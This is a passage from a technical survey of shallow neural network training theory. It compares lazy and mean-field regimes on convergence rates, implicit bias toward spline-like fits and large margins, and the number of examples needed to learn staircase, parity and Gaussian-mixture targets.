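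The theorem gives no convergence rate because it assumes convergence instead of proving it. The escape argument also has no lower bound on how many neurons point in a useful direction, so the escape can take arbitrarily long. Convexity does not give a rate either, because the usual proofs of fast convergence require the loss to be convex along the paths that moving neurons follow, and it generally isn't.

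*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends the result to networks with several outputs, to activations that resemble the ReLU only for large inputs, and to attention layers with many heads. It again shows that non-optimal distributions are unstable and assumes that the flow converges.

### Rates with noise

Noise makes a rate possible. Let $\tilde\rho_t$ be the distribution to which the noisy neurons would settle if the residual stayed frozen at its value at time $t$. Convexity bounds the excess of the regularised objective $F$ by $1/\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\rho_t$ from $\tilde\rho_t$. If every $\tilde\rho_t$ satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant $C$, then $F$ also falls at a rate of at least $2/(C\beta^2)$ times that divergence. Combining the two gives

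$$F(\rho_t)-F(\rho_*)\le e^{-2t/(C\beta)}\,\big[F(\rho_0)-F(\rho_*)\big].$$

Chizat, and separately Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, proved this in 2022 for neurons with bounded, smooth contributions, which rules out trainable, unbounded output weights. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022) removed that restriction by strengthening the weight decay. The curvature of a neuron's contribution can grow in proportion to the size of its output weight, $|a|$. The usual penalty $|\theta|^2$ has constant curvature and cannot control this growth, but a penalty that grows at least as fast as $|\theta|^3$ can. Zhang, Huang and Yu leave open whether ordinary weight decay is enough.

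The assumptions behind the guaranteed rate exclude the ReLU, which is not twice differentiable, and the squared loss, whose derivative is unbounded. The constant $C$ can also be exponentially large in $\beta$, so the guaranteed rate is fast only with strong noise.

### A rate for ReLU networks near the optimum

In 2026, Chizat and colleagues gave the first explicit convergence rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained without noise. They assume balanced neurons, positive output weights, and a target that is itself an infinitely wide network of this kind. Under these assumptions, the loss measures a distance between the network's distribution of neuron directions and the target's.

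They first solve a simpler problem, on a torus instead of a sphere, with an interaction between neurons that has the same singularity as in the ReLU case. If the distributions differ by a small wave of frequency $k$ and the target is uniform, the wave decays at a rate proportional to $k^{-(d+1)}$. This is the same law that the ReLU kink gives for the residual. If the initial density has $\gamma>d/2$ derivatives, in the square-integrable sense, the theorem gives

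$$L(t)\lesssim t^{-(2\gamma+d+3)/(d+1)}.$$

For $d=4$ and $\gamma=3$ the exponent is 2.6, compared with 0.6 for the random-network target above. It is larger because the theorem assumes smooth densities, so there is little error at high frequencies. The general exponent is sharp for a uniform target. A correspondence between the two problems gives an explicit polynomial rate for the ReLU network.

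The torus theorem requires the network to start close to the target, and the target's density to be smooth and positive everywhere. This excludes targets made of a few neurons, where moving neurons should help most. The restriction to nearby starting points may be unavoidable, since finite ReLU networks can have local minima that are not global.

Since $\gamma>d/2$, the torus rate is always faster than $t^{-2}$. Glasgow and Bruna's theorem can extend rates faster than this to finite width, but it requires a smooth activation.

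## Predicting the fitted function between data points

Infinitely many functions fit a given set of training examples exactly, so a training loss of zero does not determine which one the network has learned. In the lazy regime, the network learns the fit with the smallest RKHS norm, which is the one that kernel regression returns. In the mean-field regime, training tends towards functions with a small variation norm, which favours functions made of few neurons, but this has been proved only in special cases.

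### Why lazy training gives the smallest RKHS norm

A fixed kernel $K$ comes with an inner product between functions, which satisfies $\langle g,K(\cdot,x)\rangle=g(x)$. The RKHS norm is the length that belongs to this inner product. As the kernel regression formula shows, lazy training ends at $f_\infty=f_0+\sum_j c_jK(\cdot,x_j)$. Let $g$ be any other function that fits the data. The difference $g-f_\infty$ is zero at every training input, so its inner product with each $K(\cdot,x_j)$ is zero, and it is therefore orthogonal to $f_\infty-f_0$. By Pythagoras,

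$$\|g-f_0\|^2=\|f_\infty-f_0\|^2+\|g-f_\infty\|^2.$$

So, of all the functions that fit the data, $f_\infty$ is the closest to the initial function, and if the output starts at zero, it has the smallest norm. Luo and colleagues prove this for gradient flow in any linear model. A network that already fits the data at initialization therefore does not change during training, even if it predicts badly between the data points.

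### The ReLU kernel in terms of frequencies

To see which functions have a small norm, it helps to know how strongly the kernel acts on waves of different frequencies. Luo and colleagues computed this for ReLU networks whose biases have a large standard deviation, so that the neurons' boundaries spread evenly over the region of the data. Write $\hat r(\xi)$ for the component of the residual at frequency $\xi$, and $\hat r_{\rm data}(\xi)$ for the same component when the residual counts only at the training inputs. Up to a constant factor,

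$$\frac{d\hat r(\xi)}{dt}=-\left[\frac{\mathbb E|w|^3}{16\pi^4|\xi|^{d+3}}+\frac{\mathbb E[a^2|w|]}{4\pi^2|\xi|^{d+1}}\right]\hat r_{\rm data}(\xi).$$

The averages are over the initial neurons. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the biases. These terms contain the two directional moments of the ReLU kernel, each with an extra factor of $|w|$ because a neuron with larger input weights is more likely to have its boundary near the data.

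The powers of frequency are the ones that the kinks in the two parts of the kernel produce. In one dimension, a short calculation also gives the coefficients. A ReLU neuron is linear except at its kink, so differentiating $H_{\rm out}$ twice in $x$ and twice in $x'$ leaves only neurons with a kink at both points:

$$\partial_x^2\,\partial_{x'}^2H_{\rm out}(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[w^4\,\delta(wx+b)\,\delta(wx'+b)\big]=p_b\,\mathbb E|w|^3\,\delta(x-x').$$

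Here $p_b$ is the probability density of the bias near zero. Undoing the four derivatives divides a wave of angular frequency $\omega=2\pi\xi$ by $\omega^4$. The bias part needs only two derivatives, which gives $\mathbb E[a^2|w|]/\omega^2$.

The formula leaves out the part of the kernel that comes from training $w$, because Luo and colleagues found that part too complicated to analyse and the formula fitted their experiments well without it. In one dimension, this part disappears if the network trains the kink positions directly. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2019 paper, with neurons $a\,\sigma(w(x-c))$ and trainable $a$, $w$ and $c$. The coefficients of $1/\omega^4$ and $1/\omega^2$ are then $\mathbb E[a^2+w^2]$ and $\mathbb E[a^2w^2]$.

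### Linear splines, cubic splines and mixtures

Call the two coefficients $A$ and $B$. Among all functions that fit the data, lazy training from zero output gives the one that minimises

$$\int\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{A/\omega^4+B/\omega^2}\,d\omega.$$

If the $A$ term dominates, this is proportional to $\int f''(x)^2dx$, and the minimiser is the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. If the $B$ term dominates, this is proportional to $\int f'(x)^2dx$, and the minimiser is the linear spline, which joins neighbouring data points by straight lines.

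The two terms are equal at the length scale $\ell=\sqrt{B/A}$. Data points much closer together than $\ell$ give a nearly linear spline, and points much farther apart give a nearly cubic one. For standard biases and independent Gaussian $a$ and $w$ with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_w$,

$$\ell=\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_w}.$$

Large initial output weights therefore favour straight lines, and large initial input weights favour smooth curves.

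For example, with the four points $(-2,0)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, solving the minimisation gives a fitted value of $1+3/(8+6\ell^2)$ at $x=0$. The fit is symmetric, so the table lists only $x\ge0$.

| Initial weights | $\ell$ | Fit at 0 | Fit at 0.5 | Fit at 1.5 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_a\ll\sigma_w$ | near 0 | 1.375 | 1.281 | 0.547 | cubic spline |
| $\sigma_a=\sigma_w$ | 0.71 | 1.273 | 1.205 | 0.534 | mixture |
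| $\sigma_a=3\sigma_w$ | 2.12 | 1.086 | 1.064 | 0.511 | nearly linear spline |
| $\sigma_a\gg\sigma_w$ | large | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | linear spline |

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2019) agree with this picture. They fitted 12 points with networks whose kinks were initially uniform on $[-1,1]$. Drawing $a$ from $[-0.1,0.1]$ and $w$ from $[-0.25,0.25]$ gave a smooth fit, while drawing both from $[-2,2]$ gave a nearly piecewise linear one. With their coefficients, $\ell$ is 0.05 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, while 12 evenly spaced points on $[-1,1]$ would be 0.18 apart. In *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting* (2021), Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained networks of 40,000 neurons from two such initializations. One network's output nearly coincided with the cubic spline and the other's with the linear spline.

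A fixed kernel can also produce a piecewise linear fit, so such a fit is not evidence of feature learning. In more than one dimension, the same minimisation still penalises high frequencies, but its solution no longer has a simple description as a spline.

### Two norms for the same function

The cubic case has a direct explanation in terms of neurons, which also shows how the variation norm differs. Suppose that all neurons have $|w|=1$, that their kinks have density $p(x)$, and that only the output weights train. If the neurons with a kink at $x$ have output weight $a(x)$, the curvature of the function there is $f''(x)=a(x)\,p(x)$. Training the output weights from zero minimises the average of $a^2$, which is

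$$\int a(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx=\int\frac{f''(x)^2}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

This is the RKHS norm squared, up to the linear part of the function. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) obtained a weighted norm of this kind in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. The norm penalizes curvature more where there are fewer kinks, and minimizing it gives the cubic spline when the kinks are uniformly distributed.

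The variation norm uses the average of $|a|$ instead of $a^2$. The penalty is then $\int|f''(x)|\,dx$, which doesn't depend on the density $p$. Concentrating the curvature of a bend at one point no longer increases the penalty, so the fit can have knots, where its slope changes abruptly.

In any dimension, Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, define the two norms side by side. Write the function as

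$$f(x)=\int g(u)\,\sigma(u\cdot x)\,\tau(du),$$

where $u$ is a unit vector of input weights and bias, $x$ includes the extra coordinate 1, and $\tau$ is the uniform distribution over directions. The RKHS norm is the smallest possible value of $\big(\int g^2d\tau\big)^{1/2}$. The variation norm is the smallest possible value of $\int|g|\,d\tau$, where $g$ may also be concentrated on single directions. (Their own definition also puts the output weight on the sphere, which changes the variation norm by at most a factor of 2.) If a function uses only a share $\varepsilon$ of the directions, with $g=1/\varepsilon$ there, this representation costs 1 in the variation norm and $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the RKHS norm. For one direction in ten thousand, the costs are 1 and 100.

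Weight decay leads to the variation norm because $\frac12(a^2+|w|^2)$ is at least $|a||w|$, with equality when $|a|=|w|$. The variation norm of $f$ is thus the smallest average of $\frac12(a^2+|w|^2)$ over all neuron distributions that produce $f$. Training with a small weight-decay penalty therefore gives a fit with a nearly minimal variation norm, if it reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss.

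### How knots move to the data points

Without a penalty, one has to follow the kinks during training. A neuron's kink lies at $c=-b/w$, and the velocities of $b$ and $w$ give

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=-\frac aw\,\mathbb E\big[r(x)\,(1+cx)\,\mathbf 1\{wx+b>0\}\big].$$

*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) derives this law and a law for the change of slope at each kink. When a kink passes a training input $x_j$, that input enters or leaves the average, so the kink's velocity jumps by an amount proportional to $r(x_j)(1+x_j^2)$. If the velocities on both sides point towards $x_j$, the kink stays there. This happens when the residual at $x_j$ is large and opposite in sign to the combined effect of the other inputs on which the neuron is active.

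Williams and colleagues used this mechanism to argue that mean-field training drives kinks to some of the data points and so produces a linear spline. They described each neuron by two numbers, its contribution to the output and its angle. The full dynamics follow this description locally when $\delta=a^2-|w|^2$ is large and positive, and give the smooth fit of the kernel regime when $\delta$ is large and negative. Large output weights favour a linear spline in both accounts. In the lazy regime they do so by changing the balance of the kernel, and in the adaptive regime by making the kinks move quickly.

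### Knots between data points

Knots can also lie between training inputs. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, studied noisy gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$ on all parameters, including the biases. As the noise vanishes, the fitted function becomes piecewise linear, with at most three knots between two neighbouring training inputs. If there are three, two lie at the training inputs and one lies between them. The maximum number of knots thus depends on the number of examples, not the width.

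The proof examines the neurons whose kink is at a given $x$. With $b=-wx$ and $w>0$, such a neuron has the penalised potential

$$-aw\,s(x)+\frac\lambda2\big(a^2+w^2(1+x^2)\big),\qquad s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{x_i>x}r(x_i)\,(x_i-x).$$

If $|s(x)|<\lambda\sqrt{1+x^2}$, this expression is smallest when $a$ and $w$ are zero. Neurons with a kink at $x$ then shrink to zero as the noise vanishes, and the function has no curvature at $x$. So the function can have a knot only where $|s(x)|$ reaches $\lambda\sqrt{1+x^2}$. Between two neighbouring training inputs, $s$ is a straight line, so squaring this condition gives a quadratic in $x$. Neurons with $w<0$ give a second quadratic, with the sum taken over $x_i<x$. The function can therefore have only a few knots between the two inputs.

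The four-point example shows how much the penalty on biases matters. The next table gives $\int|f''|dx$ and the variation norm for four functions that fit the points. Only the variation norm penalizes biases. In that norm, a knot at $c$ adds $\sqrt{1+c^2}$ times the size of its change in slope, and a constant adds its absolute value.

| Function | Value at 0 | Cost with free biases | Variation norm with biases |
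|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic spline | 1.375 | 2.25 | 4.35 |
| Linear spline, knots at ±1 | 1 | 2 | 3.83 |
| Single peak, knot at 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Knots at ±0.58 | 1.42 | 2 | 3.73 |

If the biases are not penalised, the last three functions tie, as do many others, including one with a smooth parabola between $-1$ and $1$. Penalising the biases breaks the tie, and the minimiser then has its knots at $\pm1/\sqrt3$, strictly between the data points, because a knot nearer the origin needs a smaller bias.

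Shevchenko and colleagues prove a similar result for the two data points $(-10,2)$ and $(10,2)$. The constant function 2 fits both with variation norm 2, while the V-shaped function $|x|/5$ fits both with norm 0.4. They show that, for $\lambda\le1$ and weak enough noise, no function that is linear between the two points minimises the penalised objective.

They attribute the difference from earlier results to the penalty, especially on the biases. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a network of 500 neurons also approached the V when they trained it with no penalty and no noise. The geometry of the data offers another reason. A neuron that is active only at $x=10$ turns towards the direction $(w,b)\propto(10,1)$, whose kink is at $-0.1$. So in this example, gradient flow itself pushes kinks towards the middle.

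The theorem applies to a smooth, truncated version of the ReLU, whose truncation level grows exponentially as the noise shrinks. It does not prove that the limiting function is unique. In the paper's simulations, networks of 500 to 5,000 neurons gave the same curve from different random initializations, which suggests that the function is unique.

### Logistic loss and the largest margin

In classification with labels $y=\pm1$, training often minimises the logistic loss, the average of $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. This loss never reaches zero at a finite output, so the output keeps growing after the network classifies every example correctly. The relevant quantity is then the output's shape after rescaling to a fixed norm. The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of $y_jf(x_j)$ over the training set.

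As the outputs grow, training tends towards a large margin because the loss depends exponentially on them. If one example has rescaled output 1 and another 1.2, then at scale 50 the second contributes $e^{-10}$ times as much to the loss as the first, so training responds almost entirely to the examples with the smallest margin.

Chizat and Bach proved that the limiting classifier of an infinitely wide network has the largest margin among all functions of variation norm at most 1. The result requires that the initial neurons cover all directions, and that the rescaled neuron distribution and the relative influence of the examples both converge. As in their 2018 theorem, they assume convergence and give no rate.

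The main theorem requires differentiable neurons, so it covers the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. They also proved a version for the ReLU with a continuous distribution of inputs, under a further assumption that they call arguably too strong.

If only the output weights train, the limit instead has the largest margin for a fixed RKHS norm, and with suitable step sizes the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of order $1/\sqrt t$. In an intermediate case, where the neurons keep their initial directions and only their sizes train, the margin approaches its maximum for the variation norm over those directions at a rate of order $\log t/\sqrt t$.

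In experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons and two-dimensional inputs, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight segments, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves. In one run, with initial weights of standard deviation 40 and a small initial step, the classifier first approached the largest-margin solution for the tangent kernel and later moved to the one for the variation norm. Under the logistic loss, this first, lazy phase has to end because the output grows without limit and the neurons eventually move far from their initial values. Under the squared loss, training can stop before the neurons move that far.

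### Squared loss without a penalty

There is no general proof that ReLU networks trained on regression without weight decay reach the smallest variation norm, and there are counterexamples. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives one with three training examples in three dimensions, where gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron does not reach the fit with the smallest weights. A single neuron with a strictly increasing activation, such as the leaky ReLU, does reach it. This is because a ReLU neuron can stop responding to some examples during training, and which ones depends on the data.

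Researchers know most about orthogonal inputs, where changing a neuron's response to one example does not affect its response to the others. Here, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2022 that balanced networks with small initial weights converge to a fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters, which is twice the variation norm. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that the 2022 proof's initialization condition requires a width that grows exponentially with the number of examples $n$. Work from 2025 showed that narrower networks typically miss this minimum, although a width of order $\log n$ is enough to fit the data.

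With orthonormal inputs, one neuron can fit all the positive targets and another all the negative ones, and this pair has the smallest norm. But a neuron that starts inactive on an example never becomes active on it. If 32 of 64 examples have positive targets, only about one neuron in four billion starts active on all 32.

Town and colleagues worked out how networks of realistic width train in the limit where the initial weights go to zero. The loss stays on a plateau while each neuron, still tiny, turns towards a sum of the unfitted examples that activate it and match its sign. The neuron with the strongest pull grows to full size first and fits all its examples at once. The loss drops, and the process repeats with the remaining examples. An algorithm computes the order and times of these drops without training the network. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at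 the predicted times.

The resulting fit has a sum of squared parameters of order $\sqrt n$, within a constant factor of the minimum. A rough calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose that $k$ examples have target 1. A single neuron that fits all of them has $|a||w|=\sqrt k$. If each new neuron instead fits half of the remaining examples, the total is

$$\sqrt{k/2}+\sqrt{k/4}+\sqrt{k/8}+\dots\approx2.4\sqrt k.$$

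A wider network has more candidate neurons, so its first neurons can fit more than half of the examples, which brings the total closer to the minimum. An infinitely wide network and one of practical width can therefore fit the same data with different functions, even though both learn features. For high-dimensional inputs that are only approximately orthogonal, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* gives the limit of training for networks of one or two neurons and bounds how far that limit is from the smallest-norm fit.

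## Predicting how much data each regime needs

Two networks that both fit their training data can need different numbers of examples to predict well on new inputs. If the target is a polynomial of degree $k$ that depends on a few unknown directions of the $d$-dimensional input, a network with a fixed kernel generally needs about $d^k$ examples. A network whose neurons move during training can often learn the same target from a constant multiple of $d$ examples. This advantage shrinks when the target has no small set of important directions, and on some image tasks lazy networks have predicted better.

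### Why a fixed kernel needs about $d^k$ examples

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere, and let the kernel depend only on the angle between two inputs, as the ReLU kernel does when the neurons' directions are evenly spread. The eigenfunctions of such a kernel are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials sorted by degree. Rotating the inputs mixes harmonics of the same degree but leaves the kernel unchanged, so all harmonics of degree $k$ share one eigenvalue. Their number is

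$$N_k=\binom{d+k-1}{k}-\binom{d+k-3}{k-2}\approx\frac{d^k}{k!}.$$

Suppose the target is the degree-$k$ harmonic that depends only on $q\cdot x$, for an unknown unit vector $q$. A kernel method trained on $n$ examples predicts $\sum_j c_jK(x,x_j)$. For any coefficients $c_j$, the degree-$k$ part of this sum lies in a space of at most $n$ dimensions that depends on the training inputs but not on $q$. The harmonics for different $q$ spread evenly over all $N_k$ dimensions, so on average at most $n/N_k$ of the target's variance lies in that space. The expected squared error is therefore at least $1-n/N_k$ times the target's variance.

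| Degree $k$ | Harmonics for $d=100$ | Largest average share that 10,000 examples can capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 100% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.23% |

The argument also works without rotations. If the inputs are lists of 100 random signs and the target is the product of three unknown coordinates, the 161,700 possible targets are uncorrelated with one another. Any method that combines features chosen in advance captures, on average, at most a fraction $n/161{,}700$ of the target.

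A kernel built with knowledge of $q$ would avoid the problem. If all neurons pointed along $q$ or $-q$, the kernel would depend on the input only through $q\cdot x$, and fitting the target would be a one-dimensional problem that needs few examples. Lazy training can't produce such a kernel, because the neurons' directions barely change.

### What moving neurons need

A target that is hard for a fixed kernel can be simple for a small network. With $s=x_1+x_2+x_3$, the product of three signs is

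$$x_1x_2x_3=-1+\sigma(s+3)-2\sigma(s+1)+2\sigma(s-1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. This takes three neurons, all with the same input weights, plus a constant. Its variation norm does not depend on $d$.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, recall that if a network of variation norm $R$ represents the target, fitting the data under a bound on that norm gives an error of at most a constant times $R\sqrt{d/n}$. Order $d$ examples are therefore enough in principle, but gradient descent may not find such a fit.

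In the mean-field regime, the amount of data needed can be predicted from the training time. When each example is used for only one step, the step size must be well below $1/d$, so training for a time $T$ uses a multiple of $Td$ examples. A target that the mean-field flow learns in a time independent of $d$ therefore needs order $d$ examples.

### Quadratic targets and the number of neurons

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compared the regimes on a target $x^{\mathsf T}Bx$ with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, so their comparison concerns width, not the number of examples. Using quadratic activations, they considered training only the output weights (random features), a linearised network (the tangent model), and the input weights of the full network by stochastic gradient descent.

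The errors depend on the ratio $N/d$ and on the eigenvalues of $B$. The experiments used $d = 450$ and exponentially distributed eigenvalues. For these values, the formulas give the following errors, relative to the error of a network that always outputs the target's mean.

| Neurons | Random features | Tangent model | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 225 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
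| 450 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The tangent model fits the target along the random directions of its neurons, while the trained network finds the $N$ directions in which $B$ is largest. Once $N$ reaches $d$, the random directions span the whole space and the gap between the two models closes. Ghorbani and colleagues expect a gap to persist at larger widths for targets of degree three and above, which a tangent model with a number of neurons proportional to $d$ can't represent. Their theorem for the trained network assumes that the output weights are fixed and that $B$ has no negative eigenvalues.

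### Separating Gaussian clouds

For the two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different spreads, the bounds of Mei and colleagues require only a fixed number of neurons and order $d$ examples. One cloud has standard deviation $1+\Delta$ and the other $1-\Delta$ in an unknown subspace of dimension $\gamma d$, and both have standard deviation 1 in all other directions. The network has no biases or output weights, and its activation is a ramp between two flat parts. The initial weight vectors have uniformly distributed directions, and their lengths follow a distribution with bounded density that already gives a lower loss than a network that always outputs zero.

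Under these conditions, training brings the loss within any chosen margin of its lowest possible value with high probability, in a time that does not grow with $d$.

However, this example does not separate the two regimes, because a fixed kernel can also use the difference in length between the two clouds. When $d=400$, $\gamma=\frac12$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the squared length $|x|^2$ averages 488 in one cloud and 328 in the other, with standard deviations of about 35 and 24, so a threshold on the length alone classifies more than 99 percent of inputs correctly.

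Ghorbani and colleagues studied a harder mixture, with covariances $I+\Delta$ and $I-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has diagonal entries of order $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose that half of these entries are $2/\sqrt d$ and half are $-2/\sqrt d$, so that the average lengths of the two components agree. Random features then have a loss of 1, the same as a constant output, even if their number is a large multiple of $d$. The tangent model and the full network both reach $\frac13$ once they have $d$ neurons, so the lazy regime fails here only if the input weights are not trained.

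The two regimes need different numbers of examples only when the labels depend on a few hidden directions. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, placed four Gaussian clouds at the corners of a square in two of the $d$ dimensions and gave opposite corners the same label. No linear rule works, and the useful signal is a product of two unknown directions. There are about $d^2/2$ such products, and lazy methods need order $d^2$ examples to beat random guessing. A network with four ReLU neurons came close to the lowest possible error with order $d$ examples.

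For $d=10{,}000$, with 20,000 random features and 20,000 examples, the features beat guessing only when the ratio of the distance between the clouds to their spread is well above 8. Even at a ratio of 2, a classifier that knows the centres is wrong only about 14 percent of the time. The derivation is not fully rigorous, and the network is not in the mean-field limit because its width stays fixed while $d$ grows. Adding neurons made the network learn faster but did not improve its final error.

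### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which targets a mean-field network can learn from order $d$ examples. Their inputs are lists of $d$ random signs, and the target depends on a few unknown coordinates $z_1,z_2,\dots$ Two examples show the difference:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

Any linear method needs order $d^3$ examples for either target. Mean-field training learns $h_2$ from order $d$ examples but not $h_1$.

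The reason lies in the first moments of training. Let $u_1,u_2,u_3$ be one neuron's weights on the relevant coordinates. They start at about $1/\sqrt d$, which is practically zero. The network's output is still small, so the residual is nearly the target itself, and $\dot u_i=a\,\mathbb E[h(z)\,\sigma'(u\cdot z)\,z_i]$. Expanding $\sigma'$ around zero for the target $h_2$ gives, to leading order,

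$$\dot u_1\approx a\,\sigma'(0),\qquad \dot u_2\approx a\,\sigma''(0)\,u_1,\qquad \dot u_3\approx a\,\sigma'''(0)\,u_1u_2.$$

The linear term $z_1$ makes $u_1$ grow immediately. The term $z_1z_2$ makes $u_2$ grow only after $u_1$ has grown, and the last term makes $u_3$ grow only after $u_2$ has. The three weights grow like $t$, $t^2$ and $t^4$, at rates that do not depend on $d$.

For $h_1$, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so if all three start at zero, they stay there. If they start at $1/\sqrt d$, they take time of order $\sqrt d$ to become large.

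A target has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. The target $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has the property, but $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ does not, because $z_3z_4$ introduces two new coordinates. Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning from order $d$ examples. It is also sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients, although learning fails for some symmetric targets that have it.

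The positive result is for a network whose input weights are trained before its output weights. If the number of relevant coordinates grows slowly with $d$, this network needs only polynomially many examples in $d$, while linear methods need more than any polynomial.

Chen and Ge extended the condition to Gaussian inputs and to targets that depend on an arbitrary subspace instead of a few coordinates. Their condition also depends on the activation. With $\sigma(z)=z$, for example, the network cannot learn even the staircase $h_2$. For their positive result, they average the outputs of several independent training runs, one for each dimension of the subspace, and the loss then falls exponentially at a rate independent of $d$. They also note that the negative results assume that training uses each example only once. Gradient descent can learn some targets from fewer examples if it reuses them.

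### Gradient descent without separate stages

Training the layers one after the other simplifies proofs but is uncommon in practice. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) instead analyzes a network trained with one procedure throughout. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the target is an even polynomial of degree 4 in $q\cdot x$. The network has unit-length input weights, fixed equal output weights and an activation of degree 4. About $d^{3.1}$ examples and $d^{4.05}$ neurons suffice to learn the target, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a kernel that depends only on $x\cdot x'$ needs about $d^4$ examples.

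The quadratic part of the target makes this possible, much as the first step of a staircase does. Early in training it acts on each neuron like the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication. Each neuron's overlap with $q$ grows by nearly the same factor, from about $1/\sqrt d$ to nearly order one, in time of order $\log d$. The network can then fit the degree-4 part along a direction it has already found. The theorem excludes targets without a quadratic part.

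The main difficulty is again bounding the gap between the real network and its infinite-width limit. The usual exponential bound would give a power of $d$ whose exponent could easily exceed 4. Mahankali and colleagues kept the exponent near 3 by comparing the growth of the error directly with the growth of the overlap.

The guarantees separate the two methods only in very high dimension. The kernel theorem rules out success with fewer than $d^4/(\ln d)^6$ examples, which exceeds the network's $d^{3.1}$ only when $d$ passes about $5\times10^8$. By the counting argument, which has no such logarithms, the kernel needs about 4.4 million examples at $d=100$, compared with 1.6 million for $d^{3.1}$. The guarantee on the network's loss is also weak, since the bound shrinks only like $1/(\log\log d)^2$.

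### Sparse parities and running time

A sparse parity, such as $h_1$ above, is the product of $k$ unknown coordinates of an input made of $d$ signs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares it to a light that $k$ of many switches control, where flipping any one of the $k$ always changes the light. Knowing fewer than $k$ of those switches reveals nothing about the light. Likewise, a parity has no lower-degree part that helps identify its coordinates, so the data look like noise until the learner has found all $k$.

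Noisy mean-field training can learn parities with a number of examples that grows only linearly with $d$, whereas kernel methods need order $d^k$. Suzuki, Wu, Oko and Nitanda proved this in 2023, and Takakura and Suzuki (2024) summarise the result in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*. However, the proof allows exponential running time, because weak noise makes the guaranteed convergence very slow.

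For small $k$, much simpler methods also learn parities from little data. With $d=100$ and $k=3$, a program can test all 161,700 triples. The parity of each wrong triple matches a random example's label half the time, so 30 examples without label errors almost certainly leave only the right triple. Gaussian elimination finds a parity of any size in polynomial time if the labels contain no errors.

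*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that researchers believe any method for learning a parity of $k$ out of $d$ input bits, with even a little label noise, needs a number of computational steps that grows like a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. A method that needs few examples may therefore still be slow. Feature learning can reduce the data needed to learn parities, but it probably can't avoid a search whose number of steps grows quickly with $k$.

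### Training as the choice of a kernel

Takakura and Suzuki connect feature learning to kernel regression by letting the output weights adapt much faster than the input weights. At every moment, the output weights then minimize the training loss plus a penalty on their squares, given the current features. This is kernel ridge regression with the kernel $H_{\text{out}}$ for the current distribution $\mu$ of the input weights. Training the input weights therefore amounts to searching for the kernel with which this regression works best.

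The search is a convex problem because the penalised loss of kernel regression is jointly convex in the fitted function and the kernel, and the kernel is linear in $\mu$. Minimising over the function therefore leaves a convex function of $\mu$. Apart from weight decay, the gradient of this function moves each neuron towards input weights for which the best output weight would be larger in absolute value, so neurons gather at the features that the current fit uses most.

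The alignment between a kernel and a target $f$ measures the result:

$$A=\frac{\mathbb E[f(x)\,H(x,x')\,f(x')]}{\mathbb E[f(x)^2]\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[H(x,x')^2]}}.$$

The alignment equals 1 if $H(x,x')$ is proportional to $f(x)f(x')$. A rotation-invariant kernel has $d$ linear eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue, so its alignment with a target $q\cdot x$ is at most $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.1 for $d=100$. Takakura and Suzuki prove that, for targets that depend on one direction, training raises the alignment from order $1/\sqrt d$ to order one.

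Noise in the observed labels biases this search towards kernels with many degrees of freedom, a measure of how many independent functions kernel regression can fit. Adding random noise to the labels during training counteracts this bias. The theory requires a bounded activation such as tanh, and its convergence rate again becomes exponentially small as the injected noise weakens.

### Sharp thresholds in the amount of data

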